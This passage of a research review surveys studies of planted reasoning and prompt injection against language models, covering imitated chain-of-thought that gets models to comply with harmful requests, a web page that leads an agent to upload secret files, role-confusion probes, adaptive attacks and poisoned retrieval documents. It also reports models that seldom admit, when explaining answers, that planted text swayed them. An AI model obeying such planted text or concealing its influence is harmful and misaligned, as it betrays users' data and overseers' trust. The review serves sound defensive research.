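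Whether a model discloses the influence of planted reasoning should be measured separately from whether it adopts that reasoning. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a test in which a sentence naming a wrong option made models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models credited the sentence in 1.8% of cases or fewer, and the fourth in 6.4%. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used questions whose answers almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein in a list of great scientists. They then inserted a plausible reason to leave that item out directly into the model's reasoning trace. This reduced how often DeepSeek-R1 included the expected item from 99.7% to 43.6%. When asked about the omission, the model acknowledged the inserted reason in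 35.3% of cases.

An answer that does not mention the added sentence may or may not have followed it. In the medical study, 61% to 88% of such answers followed the sentence when it was a bare assertion, but only 2% to 15% did when it was a made-up finding. The scoring method also affects the results. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two ways of grading whether models acknowledged hints gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

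Internal probes are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Ye and colleagues used them to estimate which role a model assigns to a piece of text. Probes can detect role confusion before the model answers, but they require access to the model's internals. Detecting confusion also doesn't prove that it caused the answer, so researchers still need to change the text and see whether the answer changes.

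### Fixed and adaptive attacks

An attack can be fixed, using text the attacker hasn't tested on the target, or adaptive, with the attacker revising the text after seeing the result. In *AdversarialCoT*, up to three rounds of revision raised the success rate from 40% to 71%. After revision, the documents were fetched more often (up from 76% to 91%) and, once fetched, misled the model more often (up from 52.6% to 78.0%).

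Adaptive attackers do better partly because they find better text and partly because they get more attempts. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, that is 98% over 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues use this calculation to criticise a published comparison of two ways to make models comply with harmful requests. One method scored 89% using the best of 392 responses, while the other scored 31% using only one.

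*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured both advantages on a Claude model from October 2024. Repeating attacks 25 times on five tasks raised average success from 57% to 80%. If attacks had been 57% likely to succeed per attempt on every task, the result would have been almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. Separately, testers developed new attacks on one group of user tasks and tried them on another. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. Because the final tasks were new, lucky runs during development can't explain the gap.

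Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look much safer than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve defences with adaptive attacks, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. In the original evaluations, the rates for most of these defences were near zero. The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), where the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences on one small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

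A defence with a 5% rate under fixed attacks isn't necessarily better than one with a 40% rate under adaptive attacks, because the second faced a harder test. Even two adaptive tests may differ in how many attempts they allow and what the attacker can see. An adaptive attack can also fail because it has no successes to learn from. This happened in most configurations when *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with an automatic attacker, and *RAISED* explicitly does not count it as evidence of robustness.

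The same caution applies to comparisons between planted reasoning and bare claims. Song and colleagues revised their reasoning documents against the target model but did not revise the one-sentence claims, so the gap partly reflects the extra revision. In the worked example, the 30 points would be a fair estimate of what the reasoning adds only if the attacker had put as much effort into the bare claim as into the reasoning.

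## Why would a model treat someone else's text as its own thinking?

Suppose the refund assistant reads letter (c), which contains a finished check written like a reasoning trace, and pays out. One explanation is mistaken authorship, meaning the assistant thinks it did the check itself. A reasoning model normally relies on its earlier steps without redoing them, and Ye and colleagues point out that reasoning would be useless otherwise. The model therefore scrutinizes text it mistakes for its own work less than it would a customer's letter.

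The assistant might instead be deferring to evidence: it recognizes that the passage came with the letter but accepts it because it looks like a competent record of a check. People constantly do this with documents, and they are often right to.

Alternatively, the model might just be copying words. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their input, so reading that a request passes makes the model more likely to write the same thing, whoever it takes the writer to be.

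More than one of these can be at work in the same case, but they predict different results when a researcher edits the letter.

| Change to letter (c) | Mistaken authorship | Deference to evidence | Copying of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same argument in ordinary prose | Far fewer refunds | About as many | Fewer, if the edit removes the words the model would copy |
| Same style, absurd reasons | About as many | Far fewer | About as many |
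| A clear note that the customer wrote it | Fewer, if the note changes whose text the model takes it for | Fewer, if the model distrusts customers | About as many |

Ye and colleagues made the first two of these changes in a study of harmful requests, then looked inside several models for signs that the models had misidentified who wrote the text.

### Imitated thinking in a chat

The study began with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set for testing whether models refuse. For each request, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a passage that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that some policy allowed the request. Ye and colleagues sent the request and the passage together as one user message and did not revise passages that failed.

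The six targets were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5, all made by OpenAI. They gave harmful answers to 0% to 4% of the plain requests, and OpenAI had reported similarly low rates for standard attempts to get around the models' safeguards. With imitated thinking added, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the GPT-5 models 17% to 52% of the time. The method also worked on three models from other companies, with compliance rates of 92% for GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% for MiniMax-M2.

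Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether each answer was harmful. A different judge would be better, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a rise from under 5% to over 80%.

In this test, the pre-written reasoning comes from the user, whom the model is meant to serve, as if a customer had typed the finished check into the shop's chat window. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when a stranger plants such text in a document.

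### Imitated thinking on a web page

In the second experiment, which did involve documents, an agent with command-line access had to summarise a Wikipedia page, and its workspace contained a file of made-up passwords and other secrets. Ye and colleagues prepared two versions of each of 100 pages. One hid a fake user command to send the file to an outside server. The other hid the same command and a paragraph of imitated thinking that approved the upload.

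On most models, the added paragraph raised the success rate from 0–2% to 56–70%. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, where the command alone worked 26% of the time. An attempt to send the file counted as a success even if the upload failed.

In one published run, the user had warned the agent not to carry out malicious commands from the page. The agent noted in its reasoning that uploading secrets wasn't allowed, but the planted paragraph overrode this, and the agent uploaded them anyway. The agent may have mistaken the paragraph for its own thinking, or it may have deferred to the paragraph's made-up rule permitting the upload.

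### Absurd reasons and ordinary prose

To test whether the quality of the argument mattered, the researchers repeated the chat test with imitated thinking that depended on absurd conditions, such as the user owning a lucky coin or wearing a green shirt. These passages worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. A model that was weighing the passages as evidence should have given the absurd ones less weight, so this result counts against deference as the explanation.

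The absurd passages don't rule out deference, because they also referred to a policy that allowed the request. A model might defer to anything that looks like an official rule, even a silly one.

Next, Gemini rewrote each passage in more normal language, with instructions to preserve the content but drop the unusual syntax, repetition and terminology. To a human reader, the two versions make the same argument, but the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a steep fall on every model.

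This is the strongest behavioural evidence for mistaken authorship, though the rewriting may have changed more than the apparent author. Removing the repetition left fewer statements of the conclusion for the model to copy. A passage in ordinary prose may also look less like an internal policy note, which would give a deferential model less reason to trust it. Answers alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so Ye and colleagues examined the models' internal activity.

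### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues trained their probes, which estimate the role a model assigns to each word, as follows:

1. Take 250 passages of web text that aren't conversations.
2. Copy each passage five times and put different role tags around each copy: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool.
3. Run every copy through the model and record its internal activity at each word, leaving out the tags themselves.
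4. Train a simple classifier to work out from this activity which tags surrounded the word.

A classifier trained on real conversations could succeed by recognising style, because users ask questions and reasoning traces sound clipped. Here the same words appear under every tag, so the classifier has to learn how the tag affects the model's internal activity. In some models, the reasoning comes before the answer in the assistant's message. For these, the researchers added random filler text so that the classifier couldn't use a word's position as a clue.

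For any new word, the probe gives a probability for each role:

reasoning score = P(reasoning role | the model's internal activity at that word)

Ye and colleagues call this score "CoTness" and define a user score and a tool score in the same way. They accepted a probe only if it could identify roles in both new web text and real conversations, which were not in its training data.

The probes are linear, so they can detect a role only if a weighted sum of the model's activity can pick it out. In their later write-up, Ye and colleagues say that user and assistant text were clearly separable in every model they tested, but that reasoning was clearly separable in fewer of them. Most of the internal evidence about imitated thinking comes from gpt-oss-20b, the model with the clearest separation.

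### Removing and changing the tags

The researchers tried the probes on a conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. With the correct tags, the average reasoning score was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers.

They then removed all the tags. A probe that had learned only the effects of tags should have found nothing, but the reasoning still scored 83%. Finally, they put the entire conversation inside user tags. The reasoning scored 85% again, and its user score was only 2%.

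In this model, writing that sounds like reasoning produces much the same internal activity as the reasoning tag, even when the text carries a contradictory tag. The model could therefore treat letter (c) as the assistant's own work despite its tool tag.

A larger test used 200 real conversations and four open models. This time the researchers put the users' messages inside tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear.

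| Model | User score, correct tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags lowered the user score on every model, but only by 3 to 12 points. If the models had gone by the tags, the user score would have been close to zero.

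Like style, a passage's position can mislead a model. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input had a system score of almost 100%, whereas a correctly tagged system instruction placed 100 tokens in scored 5%. The model seems to have learned that system instructions come first and to rely on that more than on the tag. A plain statement that the next passage comes from the user also raised the passage's user score.

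### Do the scores predict success?

Across the harmful requests, imitated thinking averaged a reasoning score of 79% on gpt-oss-20b, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest that the imitations exaggerate the features the model associates with its own thinking. An imitation's score usually started low and rose through the passage. When the imitations were rewritten in ordinary prose, their average reasoning score was 29% and their user score 63%, so the model mostly represented them correctly as user text.

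The researchers then grouped all 626 attempts, half of them rewritten, by reasoning score. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% of the time in the highest.

Much of that range reflects the difference between the original and rewritten passages, which the researchers already knew was large. A finer test on gpt-oss-20b changed one stylistic feature at a time.

| Change to the imitated thinking | Reasoning score | Success rate |
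|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| The phrase "The user" replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped syntax turned into standard sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

The success rate falls along with the score. Replacing one common phrase lowered the attack's success rate by 19 points, although the phrase has no bearing on the argument. These are only six data points from one model, but they are hard to explain if the model was responding to the merits of the argument. Copying could account for some of the drop, because a model can more easily continue text that resembles what it would write anyway.

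Ye and colleagues used a cleaner design to test planted commands. They kept the wording of a command fixed and varied the text around it, using 212 frames, some attributing the command to the user and some to a tool. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Even among frames that named the same role, each additional 10 points of user score went with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

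### Does role confusion cause the success?

Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, questioned the study's causal claim. Style might raise the probe's score and separately make the model comply. He compared the score to a thermometer reading, which predicts whether someone is ill, though cooling the thermometer doesn't cure them.

Mogford repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. Mogford then tried steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it reads, changing its representation of the text without changing the text itself. Steering the representation towards or away from "reasoning" hardly affected the success rate.

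The steering method was apparently too weak to show anything either way, although that result first looked like evidence against role confusion. As a control, Mogford steered along a direction built specifically to change whether the model complied. This also had little effect, moving one group from 25% to 19% and another from 75% to 62%.

A stronger method replaced the model's internal representation of the imitated thinking with its representation of the rewritten version. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. Mogford concluded that the causal question was still open, but noted two findings that count somewhat against role confusion. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and rewritten passages lay outside the directions the probe measures, and the probe's score no longer predicted success when the passages compared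 were in the same style. Both findings come from one model and sixteen harmful requests, so a single request changes the success rate by 6 points.

One of the study's authors, posting as charlescye, replied that the probe measures a consequence of role confusion and was not meant to identify its cause. The causal argument rests on the test with 212 frames. Since the command never changed, any other factor behind both the probe's score and the command's success would have to respond to real role tags and to false claims about the speaker, and also affect compliance. charlescye argued that such a factor would be the perceived role, or part of it.

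That argument holds only if the frames affect compliance solely by changing who seems to be speaking. But a frame could also make a command stand out on a long page, or make it look like quoted data. For imitated thinking, charlescye accepts that the case is weaker, because rewriting changes many things at once. The score also failed to predict success within one style, which charlescye suggests is because it varied too little.

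*Steering role confusion*, from the July 2026 cohort of a research programme called CAMBRIA, provides better causal evidence for planted commands. The experiment used two versions of a web page containing the same command, one attributing the command to the user and the other to a tool. The difference in gpt-oss-20b's internal activity on the command's words gave a steering direction. Steering the tool version towards "user" raised the command's success rate from almost 0% to almost 80%, and steering the user version towards "tool" reduced its success rate to almost zero. The experiment included fifty runs at each steering strength and used random directions for comparison.

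This shows that changing the representation is enough to change what the agent does, at least in this model. The direction may represent more than who is speaking, since it includes anything that differs between the two versions. Nobody has yet obtained a comparable result for the reasoning role. There is therefore good causal evidence that role confusion explains why agents obey planted commands, while the evidence for imitated thinking is the large effect of style and a matching internal score.

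### Why ordinary training doesn't prevent it

A document normally can't contain a genuine role tag. It can contain characters that look like one, but the model receives them as ordinary text. So in principle, a model can always identify the source of a passage by finding the most recent genuine tag. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) that a network with only two layers can do this.

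Judging text by its style is easier than tracking its source, and it works just as well on training data. In ordinary conversations, text that sounds like a user comes from a user, and anything that looks like a tag is a tag. A model that goes by style makes almost no mistakes, so training does little to teach it the secure rule of going by source. The mistakes appear only when an attacker writes text whose style doesn't match its source.

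Edelman and colleagues observed this in a tiny model trained on artificial conversations. After training on normal exchanges, the model identified the speaker from the content of nearby text, so imitated content made it misidentify the speaker. When they trained it to resist imitated content, it learned to rely on tags. But it couldn't distinguish real tags from fake ones, so fake tags that had previously failed to mislead it now succeeded.

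The much larger Qwen3.5-27B showed a similar gap. It was initially fooled by both imitated content and fake tags, and training it against one gave little or no protection against the other. The order of training may add to the problem. charlescye suspects that models learn most of their role behaviour from the huge text collections they are trained on first, before they see any real role tags, and that this behaviour is hard to override with later training.

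### Newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those in the original study, and Ye and colleagues' probes covered only four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models could mostly resist their imitated thinking. They think these models do so by distrusting text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning, rather than by reading tags correctly. If so, the reasoning trace may become a less reliable guide to what a model will do, because a model that doubts its own reasoning may not act on it. Ye and colleagues gave no measurements for this, and charlescye describes the link between noticing altered text and resisting injections as anecdotal.

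Newer models also differ in the cues they follow. Edelman and colleagues inserted misleading text into conversations and asked models whether a particular phrase came from a tool. Fake tags fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitated content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to imitated content than to fake tags. For imitated thinking, Illendula and colleagues found that adding thinking tags more than tripled the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash. The claim that style overrides tags may therefore describe the original models better than current ones.

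Models can still be misled about where text comes from. Edelman and colleagues made a tool's output look like a user's request by combining imitated content with fake tags. Agents carried out the planted task more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The tasks were ordinary, such as forwarding an email, so harmfulness was no reason to refuse them. The attackers could also insert any characters they liked, which some applications would prevent.

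Other internal signals may explain an attack's success better than perceived role. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared 2,000 planted instructions per model with 1,000 harmless texts on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. An adapted role probe scored how much each text resembled system instructions. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, so 0.5 means guessing. For successful attacks, the AUROC was 0.82 on Qwen3.6 and 0.80 on Gemma 4; for failed attacks, it was 0.63 and 0.76.

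A measure of how far the model's attention had shifted from the user's task did better, with 0.95 and 0.89 on successful attacks. A model can attend closely to a passage without being wrong about who wrote it, so this result is consistent with both deference and role confusion. But the comparison isn't a fair test of Ye and colleagues' theory, because they used user scores for planted commands and reasoning scores for imitated thinking.

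### When the model knows who wrote the text

Letter (b) can mislead an assistant that knows exactly who wrote it, so role confusion isn't needed to explain it. The same may be true of some of Ye and colleagues' results, since a tenth of their rewritten passages still worked even though the model mostly represented them as user text.

Linzmayer and Elhadad's medical questions are another example of deference, since a single sentence asserting a wrong answer doesn't resemble a model's reasoning. Deference also explains why GPT-5.4 trusted an authority's assertion much more than a patient's, because how much a reader should trust a statement depends on who made it. The decision model Jev has no reasoning trace to confuse with planted text, but swapped reasons still misled it.

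Imitating a model's style also seems unnecessary when the text is stored somewhere the model already trusts. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested false reasoning planted in the memory that agents consult between tasks. Forgeries reworded to get past a detector succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on GPT models, but only 44% of the time on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The agent may mistake the forgeries for its own notes because they are in its memory. It might also treat its memory as reliable whoever wrote it, and the success rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

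Copying is easiest to see in program code, where a model can repeat a wrong name or value character for character. It is harder to spot in a refund decision, because "the request passes" could be a copied phrase or the assistant's own conclusion. One test would be to rewrite letter (c) with different words in the same clipped style. If the assistant still gave refunds and explained them in words that weren't in the letter, simple copying would be unlikely to explain its behavior.

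*When Binaries Talk Back* (2026), a study of models that help engineers analyse compiled programs, distinguishes "authority confusion", in which a model mistakenly treats text found in a program as an instruction, from "evidence confusion", in which it mistakenly treats the text as proof. With perfect role perception, the refund assistant would not mistake letter (c) for its own work, but it could still treat the letter as proof.

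## Do systems that answer from retrieved documents follow reasoning planted in them?

Letter (c) is already in the customer's file when the refund assistant starts work. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model reads a planted document only if the search software retrieves it, and reads it alongside other documents that may give the right answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would follow imitated reasoning in retrieved documents. Reasoning models tend to use the same phrases when they go through documents, compare them and settle on an answer. The researchers hypothesized that a model might therefore mistake a document written that way for its own earlier reasoning and continue from it.

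### Documents that read like a reasoning trace

The test used 100 questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of real Bing searches and about 8.8 million passages. For each question, the researchers chose a wrong answer and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write a document with reasoning that led to it. The search software then gave the five most relevant documents to one of two models with 7 billion parameters. One was Qwen2.5-7B, a standard model, and the other was a Qwen model trained on R1's output to write reasoning traces, a method known as distillation. Despite its title, the paper didn't test R1 itself as a target.

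The documents led the standard model to the wrong answer on 56 of 100 questions and the distilled model on 61. Song and colleagues took the increase as support for their hypothesis, but a difference of five questions could easily be chance.

The result for the standard model also counts against the hypothesis. That model had no training in writing long reasoning traces, so it should have been less likely to mistake the document for its own reasoning. If mistaken authorship explained most of the attack's success, the documents should have been much less effective on this model. They may have worked on both models simply because they contained made-up facts and a complete argument. Testing this would have required putting the same facts and steps into ordinary prose, which the researchers didn't do.

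### One document per question

In the later *AdversarialCoT* study, Song and colleagues still planted only one document per question, but after each failed attempt they had another language model revise it using the target's answer and reasoning. The targets included the reasoning models Qwen3 and GLM4.5. The study used 100 questions each from MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The last two sets are based on Wikipedia, and HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one article.

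| Target | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before → after revision | 40% → 71% | 34% → 74% | 47% → 80% |
| GLM4.5, before → after revision | 29% → 59% | 21% → 52% | 39% → 71% |

Revising the documents raised the success rate by 30 to 40 points in every case. But documents revised against one model usually worked less well on another, so an attacker who can't practise on the target would probably succeed less often. The attacker also had access to the target's reasoning trace, which many commercial products don't show in full.

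The study's most informative comparison uses the two 7B models again and includes other kinds of planted text. In the table, "persuasion" is the success rate once the search software has fetched the document. The last two columns show results for the standard model and the distilled model, in that order.

| Planted document | Fetched | Persuasion | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim in one sentence | 99% | 32.2% → 24.2% | 32% → 24% |
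| Command to ignore the other documents | 95% | 68.4% → 33.7% | 65% → 32% |
| False passage in ordinary prose | 99% | 58.6% → 51.5% | 58% → 51% |
| Imitated thinking, unrevised | 74% | 71.6% → 75.7% | 53% → 56% |
| Imitated thinking, revised | 91% | 79.1% → 81.3% | 72% → 74% |

The command's overall success rate fell from 65% to 32% on the distilled model, while the rate for the unrevised imitated thinking barely changed, from 53% to 56%.

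The overall rates understate how persuasive the imitated thinking was. The search software fetched the command for 95 questions but the unrevised imitated thinking for only 74, partly because phrases typical of a reasoning trace have little to do with the question. When the standard model read the documents, the two were about equally persuasive. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) found a similar division between retrieval and response across 432 system configurations. The search software, the dataset and the number of documents fetched had the most influence on whether a planted document reached the model, while the choice of answering model had a large effect on how the system responded to it.

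Each persuasion figure is based on 74 to 99 questions, so a difference between the two models of less than about 14 points could plausibly be due to chance. The distilled model's figure for the command was 35 points lower, which shows that it resisted commands better. Its figure was 4 points higher for imitated thinking and 7 points lower for false passages in ordinary prose, and both differences are small enough to be chance. The figures therefore don't show that it was especially vulnerable to imitated thinking.

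Even the result for commands may just reflect training. The standard model was an "Instruct" version, which its developers trained specifically to follow instructions, and this could have made it more likely to follow commands. The 2026 paper does not independently confirm the 2025 result, because both papers report identical figures for the bare claim, the command and the false passage.

The style of the imitated thinking may still have had some effect. The distilled model was misled by unrevised imitated thinking 24 points more often than by a false passage in ordinary prose. But the two kinds of document also differed in content, and the search software retrieved them for different sets of questions. The revised version isn't a fair comparison either, because it went through extra revision.

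### A reason to distrust the other sources

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) provides better evidence that an argument adds to the effect of a false statement. The study tested the reasoning model GPT-5-mini on 921 factual questions. For each question, Korn planted a single passage supporting a wrong answer, in one of two versions. One stated the wrong answer as fact in a short encyclopedia-style passage. The other argued that many sources giving the correct answer were outdated and that newer data had settled the matter, which gave the model a reason to dismiss the correct documents beside it.

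In the simplest system, where the model answers once from ten passages, the plain version succeeded on 32.8% of questions and the argument on 83.0%. Some of that gap arose because the search software fetched the plain version for about 61.5% of questions and the argument for nearly all. When Korn compared the two only on questions where both had been fetched, the argument succeeded 32 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 28 to 36).

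Some of the 32 points may not come from the argument. The argument version began by repeating the question to help the search software find it, and that could also have made the passage seem more relevant to the model. Still, the sample is much larger than in *AdversarialCoT*, and both versions support the same wrong answers.

Korn also tested an agent that could keep searching until it had enough evidence. It followed the plain version on 11.4% of questions and the argument on 45.9%. Further searching reduced the effect of both, but where both versions had been fetched, the agent still followed the argument 30 percentage points more often. When the agent gave a wrong answer, it repeated one of the argument's typical phrases, such as "outdated", 63% of the time, compared with 34% for the simple system. This is consistent with the agent having accepted the argument's reason for dismissing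 other sources, but doesn't prove it.

The most resistant system read about 2,600 passages per question and wrote small programs to compare them. The planted argument succeeded 27.0% of the time, only about 8 points more than the plain version. Korn could not tell whether the comparisons helped or whether one false passage had less effect among thousands.

### Does reasoning ability protect a model?

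The 7B comparison suggests that reasoning may help against commands, but the two models could also differ in many other ways. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. They collected real search results for 225 products and, in three of the ten pages for each product, replaced the main brand with an invented one. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B recommended the invented brand 18 percentage points more often, and GLM-4.6V-Flash 9 points more often.

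The altered pages contained false facts rather than planted reasoning, and the models often added their own arguments for them. Answers that recommended an invented brand were more likely to mention popularity or community discussion, even when the altered pages mentioned neither. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't help, and on the six closed models in the study it raised the rate at which they recommended the invented brand by an average of 24 points.

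Reasoning might help a model notice a command that doesn't belong in a document, but also give it more opportunity to argue for a false fact that looks normal. This would explain both results, though nobody has tested commands, false facts and planted arguments together in one model, with reasoning on and off.

A small case study shows that reasoning doesn't reliably stop models from following planted commands either. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) asked the standard and reasoning versions of Qwen3 30B to choose among three invented applicants for a data science job. When the CVs contained no hidden command, both picked the applicant with a doctorate in computational linguistics. Wirth then hid a command in the CV of a supermarket cashier with a business degree, and both versions recommended the cashier.

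The standard version's justification for choosing the cashier cited Python experience that wasn't in the CV, which a recruiter could easily check. The reasoning version's justification was that a native German speaker would fit in better at an office in Mannheim, which is harder to dismiss. Its reasoning trace included a plan to present the cashier as the best fit.

When the hidden command also demanded absurd arguments, such as treating a mediocre grade as a strength, the standard version left out the argument about the grade. The reasoning version included it, but its letter also said that the cashier's basic skills had been "reframed", which revealed the manipulation.

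The case study has three experiments, with one published answer per model in each. Wirth didn't measure how often any of this happens and describes the study as a demonstration of a possible risk. The planted text was also an instruction, and the model wrote the persuasive reasoning afterwards, so the study gives little evidence about whether either version would adopt reasoning already in a CV.

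Evidence on model size is also mixed. In the 2025 study by Song and colleagues, which tested distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, every attack worked less well on the larger models. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that an attack that splits an argument between two documents worked better on larger models. In its example, the question is who won the 2018 football World Cup. One document says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the other says that the same team won both competitions. The model has to infer that Argentina won the World Cup, a false claim that neither document states.

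On Natural Questions, the full attack succeeded 88% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% on the much smaller Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable, because weaker models often fail to connect the two documents. But the full attack also adds endings chosen to make the documents seem more authoritative. The results without those endings are below.

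| Target | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.7% | 51.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.0% | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 49.0% | 61.3% | 28.0% |

The reasoning model from xAI was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 on two sets of questions and less vulnerable on the third. A model needs some reasoning ability to combine the documents, but these figures don't show that vulnerability rises steadily with further ability.

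The split argument shows that a model can reach a conclusion that no document states. Copying is a less likely explanation here than with a finished argument, although the model could still copy the word "Argentina". Having the model answer from each document separately keeps it from combining the two premises, but also lowers accuracy on questions that require several documents.

### Putting passages inside the model's reasoning

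Tang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that a method called Passage Injection made models more accurate. It moves the retrieved passages from the prompt to the part of the input where the model writes its reasoning. This seems risky if models trust their own reasoning, but the researchers expected it to help because reasoning models often recheck their steps and correct mistakes.

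They tested it on four sets of factual questions with five retrieved passages each. Putting passages in the reasoning also means adding an instruction about how to use them, so they ran a version that moved only the instruction. The scores are average F1 out of 100, which measures how accurate and complete an answer is.

| Model | Passages in the prompt | Only the instruction in the reasoning | Passages in the reasoning |
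|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.6 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 42.6 | 43.6 | 43.8 |

On the two smallest models, the instruction alone produced more than three-quarters of the gain. The passages made the clearest difference on Qwen3-32B, where the instruction alone slightly lowered the score.

The researchers then tested irrelevant passages from random articles and wrong passages from ConFiQA. The creators of that existing dataset had replaced the correct answer in each supporting passage with a random alternative of the same type. Passage Injection improved the scores in almost all of these tests, with especially large gains on the wrong passages. It made little difference to the larger models when they received only correct passages, so most of its benefit seems to come from helping models resist bad ones.

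One study made the model harder to mislead by placing outside text among its thoughts. The research on imitated thinking used outside text written in the style of the model's thoughts, which misled it, so the findings only appear to conflict.

Location and style may have different effects, which would reconcile these results. Tang and colleagues moved the passages without rewriting them, so they still read like an encyclopedia. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b identified text mostly by its style, even when the role tag conflicted with it. If Qwen3 does the same, it may still identify an injected passage as outside text while paying more attention to it. Text that imitates thinking stays among the documents but lacks the style that marks it as a document.

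Imitated thinking also differs in content from a passage with a randomly swapped answer. The swapped passage gives no argument for the error, and it may contradict something the model knows or another sentence in the passage, which the model could notice when it checks. In imitated thinking, every step supports the wrong answer, and the document may appear to have already dealt with objections. More checking helps less if the model checks the conclusion only against the planted steps.

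One way to test these explanations would be to rewrite each document from *AdversarialCoT* in ordinary prose, then place the original and the rewrite in the prompt and, separately, in the model's reasoning. If style matters more, the rewrite should weaken the attack in both locations. If the argument matters more, the rewrite should still mislead the model, even when placed in its reasoning.

### Current search products and research agents

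Later studies use newer systems, although they test false pages and reports instead of imitated thinking. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 topics for which the web had little reliable information. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about those topics. The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, almost always as a cited source. Only 26.8% of the responses that cited or used it included a warning.

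This shows that content from a single page can appear in real products' answers, at least on obscure topics. But a response counted as a success even if it quoted the page and then warned against it, so the number of successes doesn't measure how often the products adopted a page's claims.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, came closer to comparing a bare claim with a planted argument. They presented the same false claim about an invented brand as an unsupported assertion, as part of a natural-looking guide or review, and with apparent support from ratings, certificates and reports. Across ten agents, the more elaborate the support, the worse the agents were at recognizing the bad evidence. They resisted the final recommendation better when they could search and open pages themselves than when they received all the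 pages at once. Prompting the agents to be cautious made them check more often, but an agent that had already accepted the brand rarely rejected it after checking.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether agents that search over many steps and then write a report would endorse planted false conclusions in that report. The agents included Gemini Deep Research and two open systems running on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The planted documents supported a false conclusion on each of 100 research tasks, usually in the style of a paper from a respected institution. The researchers counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. An average of 54.7% of reports did so when a document was planted, compared with none when it wasn't.

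The comparison with no document shows that the planted text caused the false conclusions, but not how much the reasoning contributed, because no agent received a bare claim from the same institution. The document's position in the search results hardly mattered, with averages between 64.5% and 66.2% for documents at the front, spread out or at the back. Luo and Chen found that position mattered much more. An altered page in first place misled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time, while one further down misled models only 1% to 4% of the time. A research agent may open and compare many results, whereas the models in the product study answered once from a fixed list.

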